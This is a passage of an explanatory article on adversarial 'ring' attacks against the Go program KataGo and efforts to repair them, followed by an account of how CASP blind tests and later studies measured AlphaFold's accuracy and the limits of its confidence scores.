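Wu found that the network's predictions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the superko rule. He explained in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, that the same shape appears fairly often in normal games. Players usually place the stones in a different order in those games, so superko doesn't apply and the shape is harmless. He guessed that the network had learned to treat the shape as always harmless.

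This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team estimates this network is superhuman. It won less often when KataGo searched more. A human could have avoided the loss by not offering the gift.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

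Wu wrote positions by hand and kept their share of the training small. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough, more automatic approach. They began with the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, KataGo trained by playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. Then the attacker trained against the repaired KataGo. The team repeated this nine times.

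With at least 16 visits, each repaired network usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. It rarely won every game, even though these attackers played badly in general. The ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final network when the network used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. This attacker's ring enclosed only a tiny group, a change that makes little difference to a human defender.

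The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, but only because they got stuck during training. The ninth attacker also beat all those networks at high visits. Someone who had stopped after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

An outsider attacking a released program would not have its intermediate versions to practise on. To imitate this, the team trained two more attackers using only the final network. One started from the early version of the original attacker, which did not use the ring attack. Its training took 5% as much compute as that of the network it faced, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original attacker. It won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when KataGo searched much more.

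The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game by the first of these. The attacker induces KataGo to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent takes one of the points, the player takes the other. The first joint appears on move 24 and others on moves 28 and 52, and by move 102 they form part of a large ring. In another position from this attack, KataGo could have made any of several captures but fills its own last liberty instead, a mistake an amateur could have avoided simply by playing somewhere else.

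Computation limited how far the team could take this method. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much of it as training KataGo to resist them. The repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one when both had 4,096 visits:

Elo lead of the unrepaired network = 400 · log₁₀(0.66/0.34) ≈ 115

### A network that can see the whole board

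Wu had traced the flaw to the way KataGo's convolutional network passes information from stone to stone. A transformer can combine information from any two points on the board in a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play, without games from people or older programs. They estimated that it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But when they adapted the original attacker to it, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

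The original attacker also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is a low rate, but this attacker loses to novices and had never trained against a transformer.

This experiment shows that the transformer had the weakness, but not that exploiting it took little compute. Training the adapted attacker took 4.7 times as much compute in total as training the transformer. Most of that went into the original attacker. Adapting it took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

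Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. They trained a ten-block version and an ordinary ten-block convolutional network on a million games by strong human players. Then they had both networks play the original attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each:

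| | Convolutional | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attacker | 70.4% (±3.3) | 23.9% (±3.1) |
| Error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 (±0.59) | 1.07 (±0.37) |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Wins against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

ResTNet improved on every measure without any special training on rings, and it became stronger at ordinary Go. However, it still judged rings poorly. The networks predicted each point's owner on a scale from −1 (White) to +1 (Black), and the error is the average squared difference from the true owner. A network that answered 0 every time would have an error of 1, slightly lower than ResTNet's. A network that was confidently right 73% of the time and confidently wrong the rest would have an error of 0.27 × 2², or 1.08. Being confidently right or wrong fits the game results better than always answering 0, since ResTNet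 lost about a quarter of its games.

Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against ResTNet. Wu's ring positions had already reduced the same attacker's win rate to zero, and retrained attackers beat that repair. The result is therefore evidence that ResTNet judges rings better, but little evidence of how it would do against an attacker retrained against it.

### What causes the flaw

The transformer experiment makes it doubtful that convolution is the cause. The writer Gwern, who had suspected that convolutional networks were inherently vulnerable, conceded in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that he seemed to have been wrong. KataGo's network was also never purely local. One of Wu's first improvements let the network gather information from the whole board within a single layer, as he recalled in an interview on the podcast *All Things Go*, adapted in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building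 KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

But a transformer could still learn a shortcut that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings, so the experiment doesn't refute the rest of Wu's theory. In the interview he gave a different example of such a shortcut. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. A false eye looks similar, but the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it separately. Players usually tell the two apart by looking at the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent controls at least two of these, the eye is false. In a ring, though, stones that seem to be cut off from each other may be connected around the other side of the ring. The group can then survive with two eyes that count as false under this rule.

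Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and misconceptions. If it never tries to build rings, it never learns to defend against them. All the superhuman programs known to have the weakness probably trained this way, and so did the new transformer.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games instead of self-play, and it lost 70% of its games to the attacker. It was much smaller than KataGo's best networks, so it may have had other weaknesses too. Still, its failure suggests that the flaw can appear without self-play. Large rings are also rare in human games, and the simplest explanation for all these results is that the networks had trained on too few of them.

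Wu attributes the failure of the repairs to the variety of rings. Rarity alone doesn't explain it, since the repaired networks had seen a great many rings. Rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect and in whether they have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture another group outside. Each of these differences can change the right move, and together they produce an enormous number of cases. Ordinary groups have just as many cases, but self-play produces enough ordinary games to cover them reasonably well, and what the network learns from those games doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

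Once an attacker has found one case that KataGo misjudges, it gains little by looking for others. When Wu adds that case to the training games, KataGo learns to handle it and similar ones correctly, but a retrained attacker then finds a different one. Humans need far fewer examples because they understand the idea after seeing it a few times. Wu said in the podcast interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

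Population-based training, in which a program faces many different opponents, might produce rings without anyone adding them by hand. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying it, or methods like the one DeepMind used for the board game Stratego, which aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while it is under attack, which would remove the advantage all these attackers had of training against a KataGo that never changed.

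### Did the attacks become harder?

*Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks needed more computation than the attack on the unrepaired KataGo. The best evidence comes from the nine rounds. The final attacker, including everything it was built on, took 3.3 times as much computation to train as the original attacker, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with the original's 97%. Attackers trained against only the final network did well at 512 visits but couldn't beat it at 4,096, so someone who used that network with plenty of search would have been fairly safe from them.

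The evidence from Wu's own repair is weaker. The attack on the May 2024 network took more compute in total than the original attack, but less as a share of the compute used to train KataGo, and adapting the previous attacker took very little. The new attack won less often than the original had, which is a real improvement for KataGo.

None of the repairs Tseng and colleagues tested defended KataGo against all the new attackers. None made it human-robust either, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could have avoided the loss virtually every time. More search didn't reliably help. Against the strongest attackers, the repaired networks improved more slowly with extra search than they did against copies of themselves. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand, so even people who can't afford to train an attacker pose a threat.

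The repairs are valuable for reviewing ordinary games, since KataGo now correctly evaluates most rings that might come up. They are not enough for someone who has to rely on KataGo against a determined opponent. An attack now takes somewhat more processor time, but a few hundred days of it is a modest amount for a research group.

### The networks of 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers, mainly because they are stronger for the same amount of computation. According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support them was version 1.17.0, on 29 July 2026. At the end of August, volunteers' computers began using them to generate training games. A transformer is now the highest-rated network on KataGo's site, although KataGo's developers think training problems are holding the transformers back.

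Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. The log includes no adversarial tests, and the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all of those networks share. The experiment with the 2024 transformer is a reason for caution, but it is a poor guide to how these networks would do because that transformer was much weaker and had no special training on rings.

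Networks of similar strength may also have different blind spots. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a network that competitive players privately refined in 2024, and describes it as about as strong as the official networks of April 2025, or slightly stronger. But it notes that official training continued to correct particular blind spots through 2025, and that this network may lack those later corrections.

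## How blind tests established AlphaFold's accuracy

AlphaFold has no opponents searching for its weaknesses, as KataGo did, so average accuracy is a better guide to what to expect for a biologist than for a Go player facing a determined opponent. But nobody can test a prediction's accuracy until a laboratory has measured the protein's structure.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each link in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds up, and what the protein can do depends on its shape. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape creates a pocket that holds a molecule containing iron and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply,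 so they would like to predict the shape from it.

AlphaFold 2, the version DeepMind entered in CASP in 2020, first searches databases for similar sequences in other organisms. It lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with corresponding residues in each column. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, one of the databases was a collection of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples.

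The alignment is useful because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and attracts residue 85, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may stop working unless residue 85 becomes positive. Across many species, the alignment columns for these two residues will then tend to change together. A program that detects this can infer that the residues are close in the folded protein, even though 64 others separate them along the chain.

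AlphaFold 2's neural network works on the alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of residues. It repeatedly updates each table using the other. It also compares residues three at a time, because if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. Another part of the network turns the result into atom positions, and the program runs this draft through the network several more times to refine it. DeepMind trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The program also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

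This gives biologists the same abstract kind of knowledge that AlphaZero's builders had. They can't tell from it whether the network has placed a particular loop correctly, or why it put the loop there. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that AlphaFold predicts a small fraction of natural proteins well without any alignment, which they take as a sign that it has learned some of the physics of folding. It might also be drawing on similar structures from its training. Biologists can use the program without settling this, provided someone has tested it on structures that could not have been in its training data.

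### How CASP works

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run blind tests every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have nearly finished measuring a protein's structure send the protein's sequence to the organisers, who release it. Research groups then submit predicted structures before the measured one becomes public. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, groups of human experts have about two weeks to predict each structure, and automatic servers have 72 hours. A group may submit up to five predictions per structure.

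Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, without knowing which group made which model. CASP (2026) bars them from competing in the category they assess. They can add new scoring methods but also apply the previous round's where possible, so readers can see whether a change in scoring affected the results.

In the 2024 test, 110 groups made more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

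Blind testing prevents two problems that can make a program look more accurate than it is. A program tested on old structures may reproduce them from its training data. Even if its developers remove those structures from the training data, they may keep adjusting the program until it does well on the test proteins. Neither is possible when nobody outside the experimenter's laboratory has the structures being predicted.

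Developers could also report only the proteins their program handles well, but CASP's organisers choose the targets, publish everyone's results and penalise groups for the targets they skip. Each group runs its own program and chooses its settings. Stockfish's developers didn't have that control in the 2017 match against AlphaZero, and could complain afterwards that DeepMind had given their engine too little memory.

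Even when a target's structure is new, the structure of a close relative, called a template, may already be public, and a program can do well by copying it. The targets are also not a random sample of proteins. Each comes from an experimenter who expected to measure it successfully, so the test excludes proteins that nobody can measure.

### How GDT_TS scores a prediction

The assessors usually score predictions for single proteins with GDT_TS, which measures how close a predicted structure is to the measured one on a scale from 0 to 100. A program rotates and shifts the prediction to fit the measured structure as well as possible. Using one backbone atom per residue, it then counts the residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

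GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, then

GDT_TS = (70 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 87.5

The largest cut-off limits how much one bad region can lower the score. A loop that is 9 ångströms out of place lowers it as much as one that is 90 ångströms out. GDT_TS also ignores the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone, although these often determine which drugs can bind.

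If a protein has two equal halves, each predicted perfectly but joined at the wrong angle, its score may be close to 50 because the scoring program can line up only one half at a time. To avoid this distortion, the assessors divide some proteins into "evaluation units" and score these separately. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues kept two parts together only if most groups could predict their relative orientation. This rule is lenient because the score then leaves out orientation errors that nearly every group makes. The leniency probably made little difference. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 42 of the 54 units in their comparison were whole proteins, and that nearly all the joints between separated parts were likely to be flexible, so they may have no single correct angle.

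### From CASP13 to CASP15

In the early rounds, the assessors asked whether the predictions were useful at all. Groups could model a protein fairly well if the structure of a close relative was available, but had much more trouble without one.

The first version of AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. According to Understanding AI, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote afterwards of a "broad sense of existential angst" among his colleagues, who worried that industrial laboratories would do the best research from then on and leave academics with less important work. Protein structure prediction was still an unsolved problem. The Scientist puts the accuracy of the first AlphaFold and its predecessors at up to 60 percent, compared with almost 90 for AlphaFold 2. It doesn't define these percentages, but they are probably rounded GDT_TS scores.

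AlphaFold 2 made the breakthrough at CASP14 in 2020. For each evaluation unit, the organisers took the most accurate model from any group. These models had a median GDT_TS above 90, and many matched experiment about as closely as measurement uncertainty allowed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2 with largely solving structure prediction for single proteins.

Many proteins work only in complexes, in which several chains fit together. For these the big improvement came at CASP15 in 2022, after other groups had adapted AlphaFold 2. The assessors measured it by the contacts between chains, using an F1 score, which penalises both missed contacts and false ones:

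F1 = 2 × correct contacts/(real contacts + predicted contacts)

If a complex has 50 real contacts and a model predicts 40, of which 36 are correct, the score is 72/90, or 0.8.

In 2022, AlphaFold 2 with its default settings gave the best available result for about two thirds of the targets. For the others, groups did better by generating many models with different random choices and selecting from them.

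### The plateau in single proteins

By CASP16 in 2024, DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, which can also model nucleic acids and small molecules, and many groups used it through a public server. Scores for single proteins hardly changed, after rising only a little between 2020 and 2022. The remaining gains came mainly from fewer poor models, and the best scores barely rose.

Yuan and colleagues found that for every unit, at least one group got the overall fold right. The main phase had 74 units, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on how often every group would get the fold wrong for similar proteins. This limit is too low, because units from the same protein are not independent trials. It also applies to the best model from any group, which a biologist using one program can't identify without knowing the true structure. No group came close to the best model in more than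 about a fifth of the units.

The most accurate single entry was the Yang group's automatic server, which combined AlphaFold with more thorough alignments. AlphaFold 3's public server had a similar median score but produced a larger number of inaccurate models. A server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median as AlphaFold 3 but scored more than ten points lower on seven targets, three of them from viruses.

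Large size was the clearest sign that a protein's predictions might score poorly. In 21 units even the best model scored below 90, and only three of those units came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. Large proteins are harder to predict, but Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the effect to GDT_TS itself, because the same mistake lowers a large protein's score more. If a program bends the chain two degrees too far at one point, a residue 30 ångströms away moves by about 1 ångström and a residue 100 ångströms away by 3.5.

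The organisers had less evidence about other suspected weaknesses. Predictions for proteins that sit in cell membranes scored as well as others, but only 15 units from such proteins had appeared in three rounds.

### Complexes, antibodies and missing information

The median contact score for complexes in CASP16 was around 0.8. This was slightly higher than in 2022, though easier targets may explain some of the gain. The organisers think the programs could score higher before reaching the limit set by experimental accuracy.

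Antibodies were the hardest group. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years have matching changes in their sequences, which AlphaFold can use. An antibody forms within one animal's lifetime to bind a target the animal may never have met before, so the sequence alignment contains no such record of how the two fit together. One team did unusually well by combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method for fitting molecules together. It correctly modelled a small llama antibody bound to human haemoglobin. But scores were still poor for three of the eight targets, and with so few targets, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate is roughly 9% to 76%.

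Earlier rounds had also made predicting complexes easier than it is in ordinary research, because the organisers told the groups how many copies of each chain a complex contained. In CASP16 they withheld this information at first. Many groups worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes. A biologist studying an unfamiliar complex might not have a related one.

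The organisers also gave the groups about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets. The models helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not improve the best results. Yuan and colleagues call choosing among models a persistent weakness of most groups, which matters because a correct structure among thousands is useful only if someone can recognise it.

### RNA and drug molecules

AlphaFold's success with proteins did not carry over to RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds into shapes. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost all the models were poor when no template was available. Neural networks did no better than older methods. The best group, Vfold, combined the two approaches and beat AlphaFold 3, but its structures were generally not good either.

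The average score doesn't show which parts of a structure the programs got wrong. For one target, the closest model reproduced the standard base pairs, which make up RNA's double helices, with only two discrepancies. But it missed all six unusual pairs that the experimenters had observed, and it added one that wasn't there. *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, in which the experimenters themselves judged the predictions, explains that such pairs help form the regions that carry out an RNA's function, such as the active sites of RNA enzymes. A model can therefore have a reasonable overall shape but contain errors in the regions that matter most to biologists.

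The most likely reason for the poor results is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures for a network to learn from. Developers had claimed to have solved RNA structure prediction, and CASP contrasts those claims with the results of CASP16 and a later public competition. Without a blind test, it would have been much harder to distinguish those claims from the similar claim about proteins, which was largely true.

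Drug companies want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. Two of them provided unpublished data on 228 protein-ligand complexes for CASP16. AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran for comparison, placed the ligands more accurately than any of the competing groups, although results in this category often fell short of experimental accuracy. The test was fairly easy because the proteins were well-known drug targets that already had some related complexes in the public archive. It was also narrow, since one protein accounted for 189 of the 228 complexes, and success with many ligands on the same protein is weak evidence about other proteins.

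For almost every ligand, at least one group made an accurate prediction, but most methods produced many bad ones. Running several programs would therefore help only if there were a reliable way to pick out the accurate prediction.

### When the measurement becomes the limit

CASP can't distinguish between two very accurate programs, because measured structures contain errors too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measured structure has a typical error of 0.6 ångströms. Program A also has a typical error of 0.6, and program B has half that. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add up, so the programs' typical distances from the measured structure are

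A: √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

B: √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67

B is twice as accurate, but its distance from the measurement is only about a fifth smaller. A perfect program would still appear 0.6 ångströms off.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think predictions for most single proteins have reached this limit. Predictions agree better with higher-resolution measurements, as one would expect if inaccurate measurements were lowering the scores. But large, flexible proteins are hard both to measure and to predict, which would produce the same pattern. The plateau may also partly reflect how much the leading groups depend on AlphaFold. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) write in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* that backbone predictions have barely any room for improvement, but that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain difficult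 to predict.

Predictions this accurate can help correct experimental results. After CASP14, the organisers gave AlphaFold 2's models of seven unsolved targets to the laboratories working on them. The models helped the experimenters solve four of the structures and improve another they had already solved.

AlphaFold's predictions can help crystallographers solve structures because X-ray data are incomplete. A detector records how strong each scattered wave is but not where its peaks fall, and experimenters need both to locate the atoms. A nearly correct model provides a first guess at the missing peak positions. If that guess leads to a structure that fits the recorded data well, the experimenters have also checked the model against data that AlphaFold never saw.

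Cryo-electron microscopy combines many images of frozen molecules into a three-dimensional map. An experimenter then interprets the map by fitting atoms into it and can make mistakes, so the map is better ground truth than the published structure. In CASP16, an assessor also compared how well the measured and predicted structures fitted these maps, and suggested possible corrections to three of the measured ones.

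A mismatch between a prediction and an experiment doesn't by itself show which is wrong. For one viral protein in CASP16, most models contained a long, straight helix where the measured chain folded back on itself. The experimenters had used a shortened version of the protein, and later work on related proteins confirmed that cutting the chain changes its shape. The programs had probably predicted the shape of the full protein. In another case, many models showed a helix where the experiment showed a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the protein can take both shapes, but nobody has tested this.

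The blind test may become less independent as experimenters come to use AlphaFold models to build their structures. Where the data are blurred, an experimenter who starts from AlphaFold's model may not correct a mistake in it, and the assessors would then score that mistake as correct. Comparing predictions directly with the raw data reduces this risk. Shin's team had a similar problem when they used KataGo to grade professionals who had learned from programs like it.

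### CASP17

For CASP17 in 2026, the organisers focused on problems the programs had not solved. They gave immune complexes their own category and asked experimenters for large proteins, membrane proteins, and proteins with few known relatives. They also asked groups to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA and ligand models. Partway through the season, CASP (2026) had released 35 RNA targets, compared with 31 protein targets in the first stage.

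The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The same day, Mao and Yang (2026) reported the results of a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team ranked first for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes, and for predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contained.

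The supercomputer centre, one of the winning partners, reported the results as ranks without accuracy scores. A first place shows only that the other groups did worse. Vfold led the RNA category in 2024 though most of its structures were poor. The Tianjin team's rank therefore doesn't show that its program can reliably predict how an antibody binds, or that accuracy on single proteins has started improving again after levelling off.

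The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines and selects from their candidate structures. Its success fits the finding from CASP16 that the field's programs together often produce a good structure when individual programs don't. EnsembleFold has to select without the measured structure, and Mao and Yang report that the team also came first in three rankings for estimating how accurate models are. Biologists also need to estimate a model's accuracy when they use AlphaFold on a protein whose structure nobody has measured.

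## Where confident AlphaFold predictions are wrong

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer AlphaFold 2's predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. Measuring one structure can take months, so laboratories will never measure most of these proteins. Users usually can't compare a prediction with the real structure, as CASP's assessors do, so they rely on AlphaFold's own estimate of how accurate each part of the prediction is. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost, so a program's confidence estimates need testing as well as its predictions.

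### How AlphaFold estimates its own error

AlphaFold gives every residue a pLDDT score from 0 to 100. This is a prediction of another score, LDDT, which researchers can calculate only if they have the measured structure. They list the distances from a residue to its neighbours within 15 ångströms. Then they count how many of those distances the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four percentages. If the prediction reproduces 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the distances, the residue's LDDT is

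(60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4 = 83.75

AlphaFold learned to estimate this score from proteins with known structures. DeepMind calculated the true LDDT of every residue in each training prediction and trained an extra part of the network to estimate it from the network's activations. The network also estimates the score for new proteins, but nobody has the true score for those. By convention, a pLDDT above 70 means that the backbone is probably right, and one above 90 means that the prediction should agree closely with experiment.

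Because LDDT uses only short distances, every residue in a protein can have a high pLDDT even if AlphaFold has joined the protein's two halves at the wrong angle. A second estimate, the predicted aligned error, covers this case. For each pair of residues A and B, it estimates how many ångströms out of place B would be if someone lined up the predicted and measured structures at A. If the values are low within each half but high between the halves, a biologist can trust the shape of each half but not the angle between them. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) note in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that many AlphaFold models have large errors of this kind, and that the predicted aligned error clearly indicates when angles are uncertain.

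AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is based on one backbone atom per residue, so a residue with a high score may still have its side chain in the wrong place. Neither of the two confidence estimates shows whether the protein has a second shape or whether a mutation would destabilise it.

DeepMind found that pLDDT was unbiased, meaning it was as likely to be too low as too high. Its correlation with the true LDDT was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% (0.76 squared) of the variation in accuracy. This makes it useful, but it can still be seriously wrong about individual residues.

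Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from DeepMind, reports that low confidence scores (pLDDT) are one of the best available signs of disorder. AlphaFold still has to give every atom in these regions a position. AlphaFold 2 usually draws a disordered region as a long, loose loop, which experienced users recognise. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by starting from random atom positions and gradually removing the randomness, and DeepMind's researchers found that it tended to produce false structure in these regions that looked compact and plausible. They reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's loops to its training data, but a user who ignores the scores could still mistake a false helix for a real one.

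### A comparison with crystal data

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested confident predictions against X-ray data. Crystallographers use such data to calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where a molecule's electrons are, and then fit atoms into it. The calculation needs a starting model, and the map can resemble that model as a result. Maps based on the published structures might therefore have made AlphaFold's predictions look less accurate than they were.

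To avoid this, the team calculated new maps from the raw data, starting from AlphaFold predictions and never using the published structures, so any remaining bias would favour AlphaFold. They began with 215 structures newer than AlphaFold 2's training data and kept the 102 with the best maps.

The published structures fitted these maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. Where AlphaFold disagreed with a published structure, the maps generally supported the published structure, although some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be right in such cases.

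The team also laid each prediction over the published structure and measured how far apart the matching backbone atoms were. For comparison, they did the same with 926 pairs of published structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal:

| | Median difference (ångströms) | Off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
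| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, different crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

pLDDT sorts good predictions from bad ones quite well, but one residue in ten in the top band was badly misplaced. The median error of 0.6 ångströms doesn't show this. If errors followed a bell curve in each direction, that median would put only about one residue in 120,000 off by more than 2 ångströms. In fact, most residues are very close to their measured positions and a minority are far from them.

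Some of those misplaced residues are not failures of pLDDT, because their short-range distances are right. A wrong angle between two parts of a protein puts many residues far from their measured positions. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction to remove large-scale distortions, the typical difference between a prediction and the published structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 ångströms. Pairs of crystals also differed by 0.4 ångströms after the same treatment.

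The team tested AlphaFold's side chains separately by attaching them to the measured backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT above 70, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the published ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold was no more accurate on residues that matter to a protein's function. The papers describing the structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold's side chains were incompatible with the data for 53 of them, again 7%.

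These figures may be too favourable to AlphaFold. In the sample, 86% of residues scored above 90, whereas only 36% of residues in human proteins do. DeepMind's own, larger comparison found a median difference of 2.3 ångströms per protein, more than twice that in the sample.

### How much of the difference is flexibility?

Proteins move, and a crystal may hold a protein in a shape it seldom has in a cell. A prediction that differs from a crystal structure could therefore be right about the protein's usual shape. In one of the 102 cases, the experimental map was blurred where AlphaFold's prediction differed from it, and Terwilliger and colleagues accept that the prediction might show a real alternative shape.

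They included the pairs of crystals to find out how far protein flexibility could explain the differences between predictions and measurements. Neighbouring molecules press on a protein differently in different crystals, yet the two measured structures differed only about half as much as a confident prediction differed from its measurement. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs came from high-resolution crystals, which rigid proteins tend to form, while the team had chosen the 215 structures as relatively hard ones to solve. It also doesn't measure how much a protein changes outside a crystal, since both structures in each pair came from crystals.

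Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite evidence from methods that don't use crystals. One is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. For 30% of the 904 human proteins in one study, AlphaFold's model scored significantly better than the published NMR structures on quality measures based on NMR data. It scored worse for only 2%. Another method chemically links residues that are close together inside living cells. For proteins without a measured structure, high-confidence predictions agreed with 92% of the links within a chain, about as many as measured structures usually do.

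This is good evidence that AlphaFold's overall shapes are realistic, but not that its side chains are placed correctly. A chemical link shows only that two residues are within reach of each other, and NMR structures are often less precise than crystal structures. Flexibility probably explains some of the errors in the table, but the crystal pairs suggest it doesn't explain most of the excess.

### Proteins that switch folds

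Some proteins have two different folds. Part of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control genes, is a pair of helices until RfaH binds the enzyme that reads DNA, and then that part refolds into a barrel of flat strands.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, collected 92 such proteins with both folds measured. They ran AlphaFold 2 and 3 with standard settings, and AlphaFold 2 with two methods that alter the sequence alignment to draw out alternative shapes. A method succeeded if both folds appeared anywhere among its models:

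| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, single chains | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| Best method with altered alignments | 18 |
| Everything combined | 32 |

Reaching the combined figure of 35% required generating more than 280,000 models, or about 3,000 per protein. The figure still overstates AlphaFold's usefulness, because someone who doesn't already know the second fold has to pick it out from thousands of candidates. The confidence scores made this harder. With the best method, the share of models that matched neither measured fold was 30% overall but nearly 70% among those with the highest confidence.

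Most of these proteins were probably in AlphaFold's training data with both folds. In about 280,000 more attempts on seven fold switchers outside that data, AlphaFold found the second fold of only one. With so few proteins, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. Still, the researchers had other evidence that AlphaFold was recalling structures. An earlier analysis had found signs of both folds in the alignments for 56 of the original 92 proteins. AlphaFold is supposed to use this information, but AlphaFold 2 missed the second fold in 35 of the 56. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested this further with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2's network trained on fewer structures, so that they could test it on folds it had never seen. They concluded that some of AlphaFold's successes depend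 on its training set.

AlphaFold can also get a protein's only measured fold wrong when its training data included a close relative with a different fold. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* gives the example of BCCIP, a human protein linked to cancer. Cells make two versions of BCCIP with entirely different folds. AlphaFold's training data included one of them, and both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict much the same fold for the other.

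DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 to predict one shape per sequence, so its failure to predict a second is as much a limit of that task as an error. Newer programs readily find a protein's dominant shape but still often struggle with alternatives, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026). Few fold switchers are known, but *Fold-switching proteins*, another review, argues that many more probably remain undiscovered, partly because prediction programs don't recognise them.

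### Mutations that should destroy the fold

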